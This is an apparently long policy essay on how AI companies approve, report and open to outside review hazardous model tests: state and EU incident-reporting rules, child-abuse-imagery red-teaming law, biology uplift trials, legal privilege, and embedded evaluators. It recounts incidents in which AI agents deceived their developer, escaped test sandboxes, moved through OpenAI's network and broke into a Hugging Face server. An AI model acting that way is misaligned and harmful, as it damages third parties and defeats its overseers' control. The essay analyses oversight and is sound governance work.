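The state would not have learned much from the report, which only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and, in California and New York, whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI voluntarily told the public more than this on 21 July.

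### How the word "evaluation" changes a duty

The exception in the fourth category is sensible because companies deliberately test whether their models will deceive them. Without it, they would have to report every test that elicited deception, and the state would receive many reports of experiments that had worked as planned.

However, the exception depends on what the company designed the test to do, not on whether the model stayed within the test's scope. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to escape their own sandboxes. If one of them deceived the company, escaped and broke into a third party's server without injuring anyone, the company could argue that it had nothing to report because it had designed the test to elicit this behaviour. The same incident might be reportable if it happened during a test of ordinary hacking skills, even though a deliberate escape test is more hazardous.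 Legislators could fix this by limiting the exception to behaviour within the test's scope.

The definition of "deploy" contains a second exception. In California and New York, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so primarily to develop or evaluate the model. Illinois also exempts sharing a model primarily for research. A company that sends an unreleased model with its filters off to Irregular or AISI for evaluation is therefore not deploying it, and does not have to publish a transparency report first.

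Some exception of this kind is necessary. The transparency report summarises risk assessments, including outside evaluators' role in them, so a company could not finish it before those evaluators had seen the model. But the exception has no conditions, so it applies whether the evaluator has a sealed network or an open connection, and whether the filters are on or off.

The term "primary purpose" is also open to interpretation. A trial on the public, like Microsoft's in India, lets people use a product and lets the company see how it behaves. A company that wanted to avoid a transparency report would have a reason to call such a trial an evaluation.

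The states could have defined "deploy" more broadly. In 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU and found that most could be read to cover more than public or commercial release, and that some explicitly included internal use. New York's first version counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for training and evaluation among other things. The amended version counts only access by third parties.

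The exception removes only the duties that depend on deployment. If a model under evaluation causes a critical safety incident, the developer still has to report it. But this duty doesn't cover incidents like those at Irregular and AISI, or the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody was hurt.

### The European Union

The AI Act has a broader exception than the state laws. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI models before they go on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

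A capture-the-flag exercise in a sandbox is meant to keep testing out of the real world, even if the sandbox turns out to have a flaw. A company that deliberately gave its agents open internet access, as Britain's AISI did, would find it harder to rely on the exception. But the Act's provisions on real-world testing deal mainly with trials of products for their intended use, so they don't fit either kind of hacking test well.

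However, another part of the Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable general-purpose models, including risks from development, and the code of practice commits signatories to doing so throughout a model's life. The most natural reading of the two parts together is that a company must account for the development of a model it sells in the EU, but the Act does not cover a research prototype that never goes on sale. If so, the model that led the Hugging Face break-in was probably exempt.

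For the models it covers, the code requires far more than the state laws. Signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for ten years after release, and give it to the AI Office on request. They also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, which comes closer to an approval record than anything the states require.

The code's reporting rules also fit the events of 2026 better. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model even if nobody is injured and the model deceived no one. The first report is due within five days, and later reports must include a root cause analysis. If a model already on sale in the EU broke into a system, the company would therefore probably have to give a fuller account under the code than any of the three states would receive.

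American officials could benefit from those accounts. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, and argue that the United States should seek one.

### The case for broader reporting

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security, even when nobody has been harmed. Companies would have to report deception or loss of control, but other incidents could also require a report.

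Their best argument is that the current definition requires a company to report only after it has established that a model used deception and that this showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Often only an investigation could settle those questions, and the purpose of a report is to let someone investigate.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

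The first version of New York's law defined a "safety incident" more broadly. The definition included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and the critical failure of technical controls. Such events counted only if there was "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in would have fitted this definition much more easily, because the definition did not require deception and made no exception for evaluations. OpenAI could still have disputed whether there was demonstrable evidence of increased risk.

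A broad rule could also produce too many reports. Agents often do things nobody asked for, and most of these are trivial, so an agency with a small staff could easily miss an important report.

Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by requiring rapid reports only for the most severe incidents. For other cases, a company could send a simple notice, followed by a fuller account once it had dealt with the problem, or include the case in a periodic report. They would also let agencies adjust the categories as they learn which reports are useful, and demand details after a serious event.

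New York's amended act already lets the state's new office consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. Without new legislation, the office could probably use this power to ask about tests with reduced safeguards. It is less clear whether the office could also restore the duty to keep test records, because the provision refers to reporting and publication but not retention.

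### Rewarding companies for not looking

A more difficult objection is that reporting duties can discourage companies from assessing their models. The state laws require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that assesses its models thoroughly has more problems to report than one that makes a superficial assessment or none at all.

Incident reports create a similar incentive, because a developer has to report what it discovers and will have less to report if it does not monitor its tests. The reporting deadlines do not penalise a company for leaving its monitors off, as OpenAI did in July, because they start to run only when the company discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one.

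The laws limit this problem somewhat by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and then to do what the framework describes. But the company writes the framework and can promise very little in it.

Arnold and Llerena answer that the law should set minimum requirements for assessments. If every developer has to carry out the same basic assessment, none can avoid a report by skipping it. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some of their reports, so that a company that looks hard for problems does not suffer for finding them. Periodic reporting also helps because, as METR and others have argued, it removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release.

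Minimum requirements are the right answer in principle, but they would be hard to write for dangerous capabilities. A rule that every new model must undergo a realistic hacking test would make every developer run a hazardous test, including developers with poor sandboxes. The rule would therefore also have to require verified isolation, live monitoring and a record of the set-up.

Like Anthropic's rules for its testing partners, these requirements should apply because of the model's capability and the missing safeguards, whatever the company calls the test.

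## Tests that need outside permission: abuse imagery and laboratory biology

No law required the companies to get outside approval before running most of the tests described so far. But checking whether a model can produce sexual images of children may be a crime, even if the tester wants to prevent such images. Measuring whether AI helps people with laboratory biology may require approval from committees that review risks to participants and laboratory safety.

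### Why a test for abuse imagery can be a crime

A company that offers an image generator needs to know whether users could get it to produce child sexual abuse material. For almost any other kind of content, the company would switch off the filters, make the request many times and count how often the model complied. In this case, each success could put an illegal image on the company's computers, so testers face the greatest legal risk when the model complies.

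US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly receive, distribute or possess child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban because it covered images that were not obscene and involved no real child. Congress then adopted a narrower definition and created a separate offence for obscene images of children, which applies even if the child does not exist. The legality of a fully synthetic image can therefore depend on whether a court would find it obscene, which testers can't know in advance.

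None of these offences has an exception for safety testing. The law offers a defence to people who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but a large test could exceed that limit within minutes. The defence also conflicts with the good practice of keeping every transcript, because a complete record of a test that produced illegal images would include those images. The company could still record who approved the test, which model and filters it used, and how often the safeguards failed.

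A company cannot authorize an employee to commit a crime. A prosecutor might well decide not to prosecute a careful tester, but a company lawyer can't promise that to the employee who has to run the test.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has written about this problem since 2024. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes Stanford research she co-wrote, which recommends that Congress create a safe harbour (legal protection) for companies that test their models for this material. She repeated the call in the New York Times in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argued that current laws deter companies from testing because they do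 not properly distinguish well-intentioned testers from malicious users.

Companies can lawfully do some of this work, such as checking whether a filter refuses a request before the image model receives it. The Tech Coalition's industry guidance, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, recommends imitating how offenders behave while staying within the law. But a company that tests only the filter doesn't learn what the model would produce if the filter failed.

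Pfefferkorn compares the situation with computer security, where the Justice Department moved to protect good-faith researchers in 2022, according to Newser. That protection is a policy on whom federal prosecutors should charge, so a later administration could withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors. Pfefferkorn is right to ask for a statute, because it would be safer for testers. The statute would need conditions, because an offender caught with illegal images could otherwise claim to have been testing a model.

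Congress does not appear to have passed such a law. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would give some legal protection to developers who screen their training data for known abuse images. That protection would be useful, but screening training data is different from testing what a finished model can produce.

The problem also arises in Germany. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke and Goger (2026) found that under German law, developers, researchers and company representatives, as well as users, may face criminal liability when a model generates this material. Liability can depend on the type of image, the company's content moderation and the model's intended purpose.

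### Britain's authorised testers

British law has covered realistic synthetic images of child abuse since 1994, when Parliament extended an older statute to "pseudo-photographs" (Mondaq, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). In November 2025, the government proposed letting approved organisations test AI models without committing an offence.

The UK government said in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that criminal liability meant developers "can’t carry out safety testing". This was a little too strong, and a Home Office minister, Hanson (2025), wrote more carefully in *Crime and Policing Bill* the same day that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". A test produces nothing illegal if the model refuses every request, but the tester cannot know beforehand that it will.

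Parliament adopted the scheme in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Secretary of State first makes regulations that create a defence for authorised testers, and both Houses of Parliament have to approve them. The minister can then authorise particular people or organisations. The government has mentioned AI developers and child protection charities as possible testers, including the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), officials in the Home Office and other departments could also be testers.

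The minister may attach conditions to an authorisation, and may later change, suspend or withdraw it. The regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine, and can require testers to pay fees to cover the government's costs. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations because, the government says, the testers may change over time and delays would leave gaps in testing. This is sensible if the conditions in the regulations are strict enough.

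The government also promised that a group of experts in AI and child safety would help design safeguards to protect sensitive data, prevent illegal content from leaking and support the researchers' wellbeing. This support matters more here than in most hazardous tests, because the people who check the results may have to look at abuse images.

An earlier version of the bill covered only tools for making abuse images. The final scheme also covers extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming children. But all the listed offences concern obscene or abusive material, so the scheme would not help a company whose model broke into someone's computer during a hacking test.

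The defence depends on who is testing as well as why, so an engineer cannot obtain it by calling the work an evaluation, and a company cannot authorise itself. The exceptions for evaluations in American AI laws depend only on the test's purpose.

The scheme is not yet working. Sections 111 and 112 took effect on 29 June 2026, but they only allow the minister to make regulations, and the government does not appear to have made any. Until it does, testers face the same legal risk as before.

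Britain is also creating an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool for producing child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. A director or manager who consents to a company's offence would commit it too, so anyone asked to approve such work has a personal reason to check what the offence covers. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce such images.

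Most tests of ordinary image models should therefore be safe from the new offence. The offence is more likely to cover a tester who retrains a model to see how easily an offender could do so, or who keeps an offender's tool to study it. The factsheet lists possession of such tools as an example of what the testing defence could permit. If the offence takes effect before the regulations do, these testers will have to rely on other defences, such as one for preventing or investigating crime. It would be better for the offence and the regulations to take effect together.

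The scheme also does not require anyone to test, so a company worried about what it might find could choose not to apply. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, an article about EU law, the charity Internet Watch Foundation argues for mandatory testing before release and warns that "Permitting testing is not the same as requiring it".

### A laboratory trial with novices

Laboratory biology tests raise a different problem because they may be legal but involve people and living material. AI companies want to know whether their models would help a novice make a biological weapon. A benchmark of virology questions measures how accurately a model answers, but not whether a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory.

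In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to test whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The group recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so this was a test with reduced safeguards.

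Over eight weeks, participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease and received safety training but no technical guidance. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from, and the researchers had publicly registered their main question before the trial began.

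AI made no significant difference to the main result, which was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and for almost every intermediate step, more people reached it with AI than without. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a substantial one.

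This result does not prove that the models were safe. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The models also date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than today's. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

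The computer-based study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, and their average score on one virology test from 0.051 to 0.277. The two results are compatible because answering a question is easier than doing the laboratory work, and both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A company might overestimate the immediate danger from beginners if it relied only on computer-based tests, or miss a real effect if it relied only on a small laboratory trial.

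### What the ethics and biosafety committees approve

Active Site needed outside approval for its trial. The Advarra Institutional Review Board, a commercial ethics board, approved the protocol and all amendments. Participants gave written consent and could withdraw without losing pay for the time they had spent.

In the United States, work like this may need approval from an institutional review board, which protects research participants, and an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews the laboratory work.

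| | Institutional review board | Institutional biosafety committee |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Research on people | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material |
| Main questions | Have the researchers minimised the risks to participants? Are the remaining risks reasonable? Is consent informed? | Are the containment, the facilities and the staff's training good enough for this material? |
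| Members | At least five, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution | At least five, including two outsiders who represent the community |
| Records | Proposals, attendance, votes, and reasons for refusing or requiring changes, kept for three years after the research ends | Minutes, which institutions have had to post online since June 2025, and reports of serious problems to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
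| When a private company needs one | If the research has federal funding or is a clinical trial of a drug or medical device, or if a contract requires it | If the company receives NIH money for this kind of work, or if local law or a contract requires it |

A review board has more power than most of the committees in AI companies' safety frameworks. Under the federal rules, an institution's officials may stop research the board has approved, but may not approve research it has rejected. At OpenAI, by contrast, leadership can reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Records like the board's would also resolve most of the hard-to-answer questions about the July 2026 hacking tests, such as who voted for the study and what they knew.

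These committees have less power over private companies than their reputation suggests. An AI company that pays for its own trial and takes no federal money may not need a review board, though it may still want one because journals, universities and cautious lawyers usually insist on it. NIH's biosafety rules are also mainly a condition of funding. Once an institution receives NIH money for this kind of research, the rules cover all such research there, including privately funded projects.

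Local law can require biosafety review where federal law does not. Hong and colleagues do not mention a biosafety committee in their account of the trial's oversight. But the city of Cambridge requires laboratories that do this kind of work, including private ones, to get a permit and follow NIH's rules, so a committee had presumably reviewed the laboratory's work. In a city without such an ordinance, the same trial might legally have gone ahead with no committee review.

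Independent boards can fail too. Commercial boards earn fees from the organisations whose research they review. In 2009, federal investigators got one such board to approve a trial of a surgical product that did not exist, although two others rejected it.

Neither committee is mainly responsible for the danger that made Active Site's trial worth running. Under the federal rules, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that research produces. A board can ask whether a participant might get hurt, but it is not supposed to refuse a trial because the results could help someone plan an attack. A biosafety committee would look at the organism, which was harmless in this trial.

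Active Site filled this gap voluntarily with an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on it, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run, but their representatives sat on the board that decided whether to publish, and a fully independent board would have been better. The paper does disclose this arrangement, and outsiders know less about how most AI tests are approved.

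### Classifying research by its effects

Separate rules cover research that could make a disease-causing organism more dangerous. Earlier US policies generally required extra review, whatever the project's title, if the organism was on a list and researchers could reasonably expect their work to have certain effects on it, such as making it spread more easily.

The rules work this way partly because the usual term, "gain-of-function research", is ambiguous. In genetics, it can cover any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, including altering bacteria so they make insulin. After two research teams announced in 2011 that they had made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, people increasingly used the term for work that might start a pandemic.

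The ambiguity of the term "gain-of-function" caused a long political dispute after the Covid pandemic began. In 2021, Senator Rand Paul accused NIH of having funded gain-of-function research at a laboratory in Wuhan, China. Anthony Fauci, then a senior NIH official, denied this based on the government's narrower definition. In 2024, Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told Congress that the answer depended on the definition, and that the agency had funded such research in the generic sense of the term. The dispute did little to establish how dangerous any particular experiment had been. The word "benchmark" causes similar but milder confusion in AI testing.

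President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 used a broader definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for new restrictions within months. The deadlines passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported that September. The White House approved a replacement for the 2024 policy on 20 July 2026, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced it eight days later.

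The new U.S. government policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily or resist treatment (Clemson University, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The policy considers the potential consequences of the research, whereas the old system relied on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). It also restricts certain research in foreign countries of concern and introduces independent assessments of some projects.

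Classifying work by its effects stops researchers from avoiding review by choosing a milder title, and it covers dangerous experiments on unlisted organisms. It also requires someone to write down, before the work starts, what it might do, which gives a reviewer something specific to challenge.

The approach still relies on predictions, often made by the people who want the project to go ahead, which is presumably why the government added independent assessments. A broad definition can also stop useful work. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the restrictions could hinder the country's response to outbreaks. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) have similar concerns.

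The ban also works mainly through federal funding. Healthcare Purchasing News notes that the policy may affect privately funded research too, but an AI company that takes no federal money has much less to lose than a university.

Even a well-drafted rule of this kind could miss Active Site's trial. The trial might have made a person with a chatbot more dangerous, but the participants worked with a harmless virus, so nothing they did would make a pathogen more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, including biology done entirely on computers. But the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. For now, it is mostly up to an AI company and any advisers it chooses to consult to judge whether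 its test could teach someone a dangerous skill.

Under the new policy, researchers must keep evaluating their studies for potential risks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News, so an early classification is not final. AI companies could adopt the same rule for all their hazardous tests. This rule would have required OpenAI to reassess its hacking test in June 2026, when on-call staff found agents moving through the company's network.

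## Legal privilege, outside investigators and access to the records

Federal rules require institutional review boards to record how their votes divided and why they rejected a study or required changes. An AI company mostly decides what to record about a hazardous test, and after an accident its lawyers have a large say in who sees those records. The lawyers can withhold some of them even from a court. The company can also invite outside investigators, but so far companies have largely set the terms.

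### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege, one of two main protections in American law, covers confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice or a lawyer gives it. Unless an exception applies, a court will not order a company to disclose them, however badly an opponent needs them. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers, because the lawyers have to find out what happened before they can advise.

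Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation, such as a consultant's analysis for the defence. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege because an opponent can obtain the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for them and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent. Courts almost never order disclosure of the lawyers' own opinions and strategy.

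Neither protection covers the underlying facts. An engineer who saw agents moving through OpenAI's network in June 2026 could not refuse to testify about it just because they later told a lawyer. Sending an existing document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged either.

A company has good reasons to run an incident inquiry through lawyers. It may have only days to decide whether the law requires a report, and it needs legal advice before anyone has established the facts. Early theories are often wrong, and a plaintiff could later present an engineer's mistaken guess as an admission. Employees may also speak more openly to a lawyer.

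That last benefit is limited because the privilege belongs to the company. The company can give an employee's interview to prosecutors without the employee's consent, and careful lawyers explain this before the interview begins.

### When a forensic report is not protected

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security company CrowdStrike. Companies often use this wording when they may want to claim privilege over an expert's work. But elsewhere in its report, OpenAI describes CrowdStrike's job as validating key findings and helping to identify changes to technology, policies and procedures, which a company would want done whether or not anyone was going to sue.

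In 2019, a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One. The bank already had an agreement with the security firm Mandiant to respond to such incidents, but after the breach its outside law firm signed a new one, under which Mandiant would do much the same work but report to the lawyers. Customers sued, and the bank refused to give them Mandiant's report. In 2020, it lost its argument that the report was legally protected.

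A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report, and a district judge upheld the order. The bank lost because it could not show that the report would have been substantially different if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The description of the work had barely changed from the bank's existing retainer with Mandiant, and the bank first paid for the report from that retainer, which it had classified as a business expense. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

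By that standard, CrowdStrike's advice on improving OpenAI's procedures looks hard to protect, while an analysis it wrote to help lawyers answer a particular claim would have a better chance. A federal court in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, would apply a somewhat more generous test to documents with two purposes. OpenAI's wording keeps open the option of claiming privilege over this work, but does not establish that it has claimed privilege over any of it.

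The retailer Target had handled the problem better after a breach in 2013. It ran two inquiries, one to investigate and respond to the breach and another to help its lawyers. A federal court in Minnesota largely protected the second from disclosure, partly because the plaintiffs could learn the facts in other ways. An AI company could also run two inquiries after a failed test, and outsiders would lose little information if the ordinary one were thorough.

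### Lawyers and youth research at Meta

The best-documented dispute about lawyers shaping a technology company's research record concerns Meta's product-safety research on young users of social media and virtual reality. That research did not involve tests of AI models, but a company could treat its hazardous AI tests in the same way.

In September 2025, the Washington Post reported that two current and two former Meta employees had given Congress documents alleging that the company had suppressed research on children's safety. They said the company changed its rules for research on sensitive topics six weeks after Frances Haugen, an earlier whistleblower, leaked internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers. They said it suggested that researchers reduce the risk of such work by involving lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, or by describing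 their findings more vaguely and avoiding terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant".

Jason Sattizahn, a former virtual reality researcher, also said that his manager had made him delete the recording of an interview. In the interview, a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother on Meta's platform.

Meta denied suppressing research. It said the employees had used a few examples to create a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division. It also said of the deleted recording that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The law does require this, but a company could comply and still keep an anonymous note of what the family had said.

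A month later, in Washington DC's lawsuit against Meta over harm to young users, Judge Yvonne Williams of the DC Superior Court found that the company's lawyers had advised researchers to "block" or "button up" findings about teenagers to limit its liability. She ordered Meta to produce the communications under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed with the order, called the discussions routine and appropriate, and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

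The exception requires much less proof than a verdict, so the judge did not have to find that Meta had committed fraud. But courts seldom apply the exception, and the ruling is stronger evidence than the whistleblowers' account alone because it rests on the lawyers' own words.

In November 2025, court filings by American school districts also alleged that Meta had ended a 2020 study, Project Mercury, after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law in a case about child safety and set penalties of $375 million. Neither the filings nor the verdict settles whether the lawyers' advice to researchers was proper.

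Some of that advice is defensible, because a researcher who writes "illegal" is usually not qualified to judge legality, and a lawyer may reasonably ask for a description of what happened instead. An edit is improper if readers can no longer tell what the researcher found. For example, a lawyer could sensibly replace "we illegally accessed a company's server" with "the agent logged in to a server belonging to another company, without permission", but replacing it with "the agent exhibited unexpected network behaviour" would hide the unauthorised access.

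Earlier legal review is not always an improvement, because a lawyer who could stop a dangerous test can also keep anyone outside the company from learning how dangerous it was.

### What outside investigators saw at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that also works on AI safety, had unusual access after the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers spent six days working at OpenAI over three visits. According to Forlini, OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, centred on 7 to 13 July.

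OpenAI chose the review period, which formally began on 26 June, but METR reports that virtually every transcript it reviewed came from 7 July or later. The researchers could say little about the run that on-call staff had allowed to continue on 27 June. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside the scope. The researchers were studying what the models did, so their report couldn't establish who had approved the test or the restart.

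METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of the review, but it could redact any other non-public information. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI limited them to thirty in the published version. The researchers also changed the published report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

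METR disclosed all this itself, and said it was aware while drafting that a review could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in next time. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that OpenAI changed them, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have had to consider that risk.

Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the review is incomplete because the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. The criticism is fair, and METR says the same, but people could not have read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days.

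The same two organisations worked under stricter terms in a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's devices with a staff member present. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers could not tell whether something important was missing.

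### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic offered more access for the investigation of its four incidents at Irregular. It says its agreement with METR covers interviews with employees, as well as transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that it will let employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

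These terms are better for finding out how a test came to be run. Investigators can check a wider set of transcripts for warnings in earlier runs, and staff can explain what they believed about the network. METR appears not to have published findings from this investigation as of early December, so nobody can yet judge how well the terms worked.

The report METR did publish in November covers a different subject, how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it is still informative about access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed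 in general terms the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, which is much better than an undisclosed omission. But they still have to trust METR's judgment of the missing evidence. This problem ought to be smaller for an approval record, since the name of the executive who accepted a risk is of no use to a competitor.

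### The embedded assessors

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved from single investigations towards standing arrangements in which outside staff work inside the company. The negotiations were mainly about publication. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

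Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would have employee-level access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders should see the material and report their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the upper two tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

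OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations. Each has its own scope, and OpenAI can request redactions and delays to publication. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce, which both evaluate AI models, have published their terms in some detail.

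| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff, as a continuing arrangement | Six staff for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety-case documents |
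| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Company's power over publication | No veto, but narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no published results on internal-only models |

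If an internal-only model led another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the last restriction would prevent Transluce from publishing results about it. However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings. The committee could then act on them, whereas a public report would not by itself change OpenAI's practices. Transluce will also disclose what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

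Under the terms Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that nobody had approved a particular test, OpenAI could decline to confirm this. Apollo could report the refusal, but it couldn't report the employee's statement unless it found a document supporting it.

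The rule has a reasonable purpose, since one employee may misremember, but it gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that would fill the gaps in its written record. Under terms like these, outside investigators need the right to explain the conditions and limitations of their work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

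OpenAI must also approve which employees Apollo's staff speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a serious omission, because an investigator would look first at Slack in a company where staff see a warning in May that security leaders don't know about in July. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

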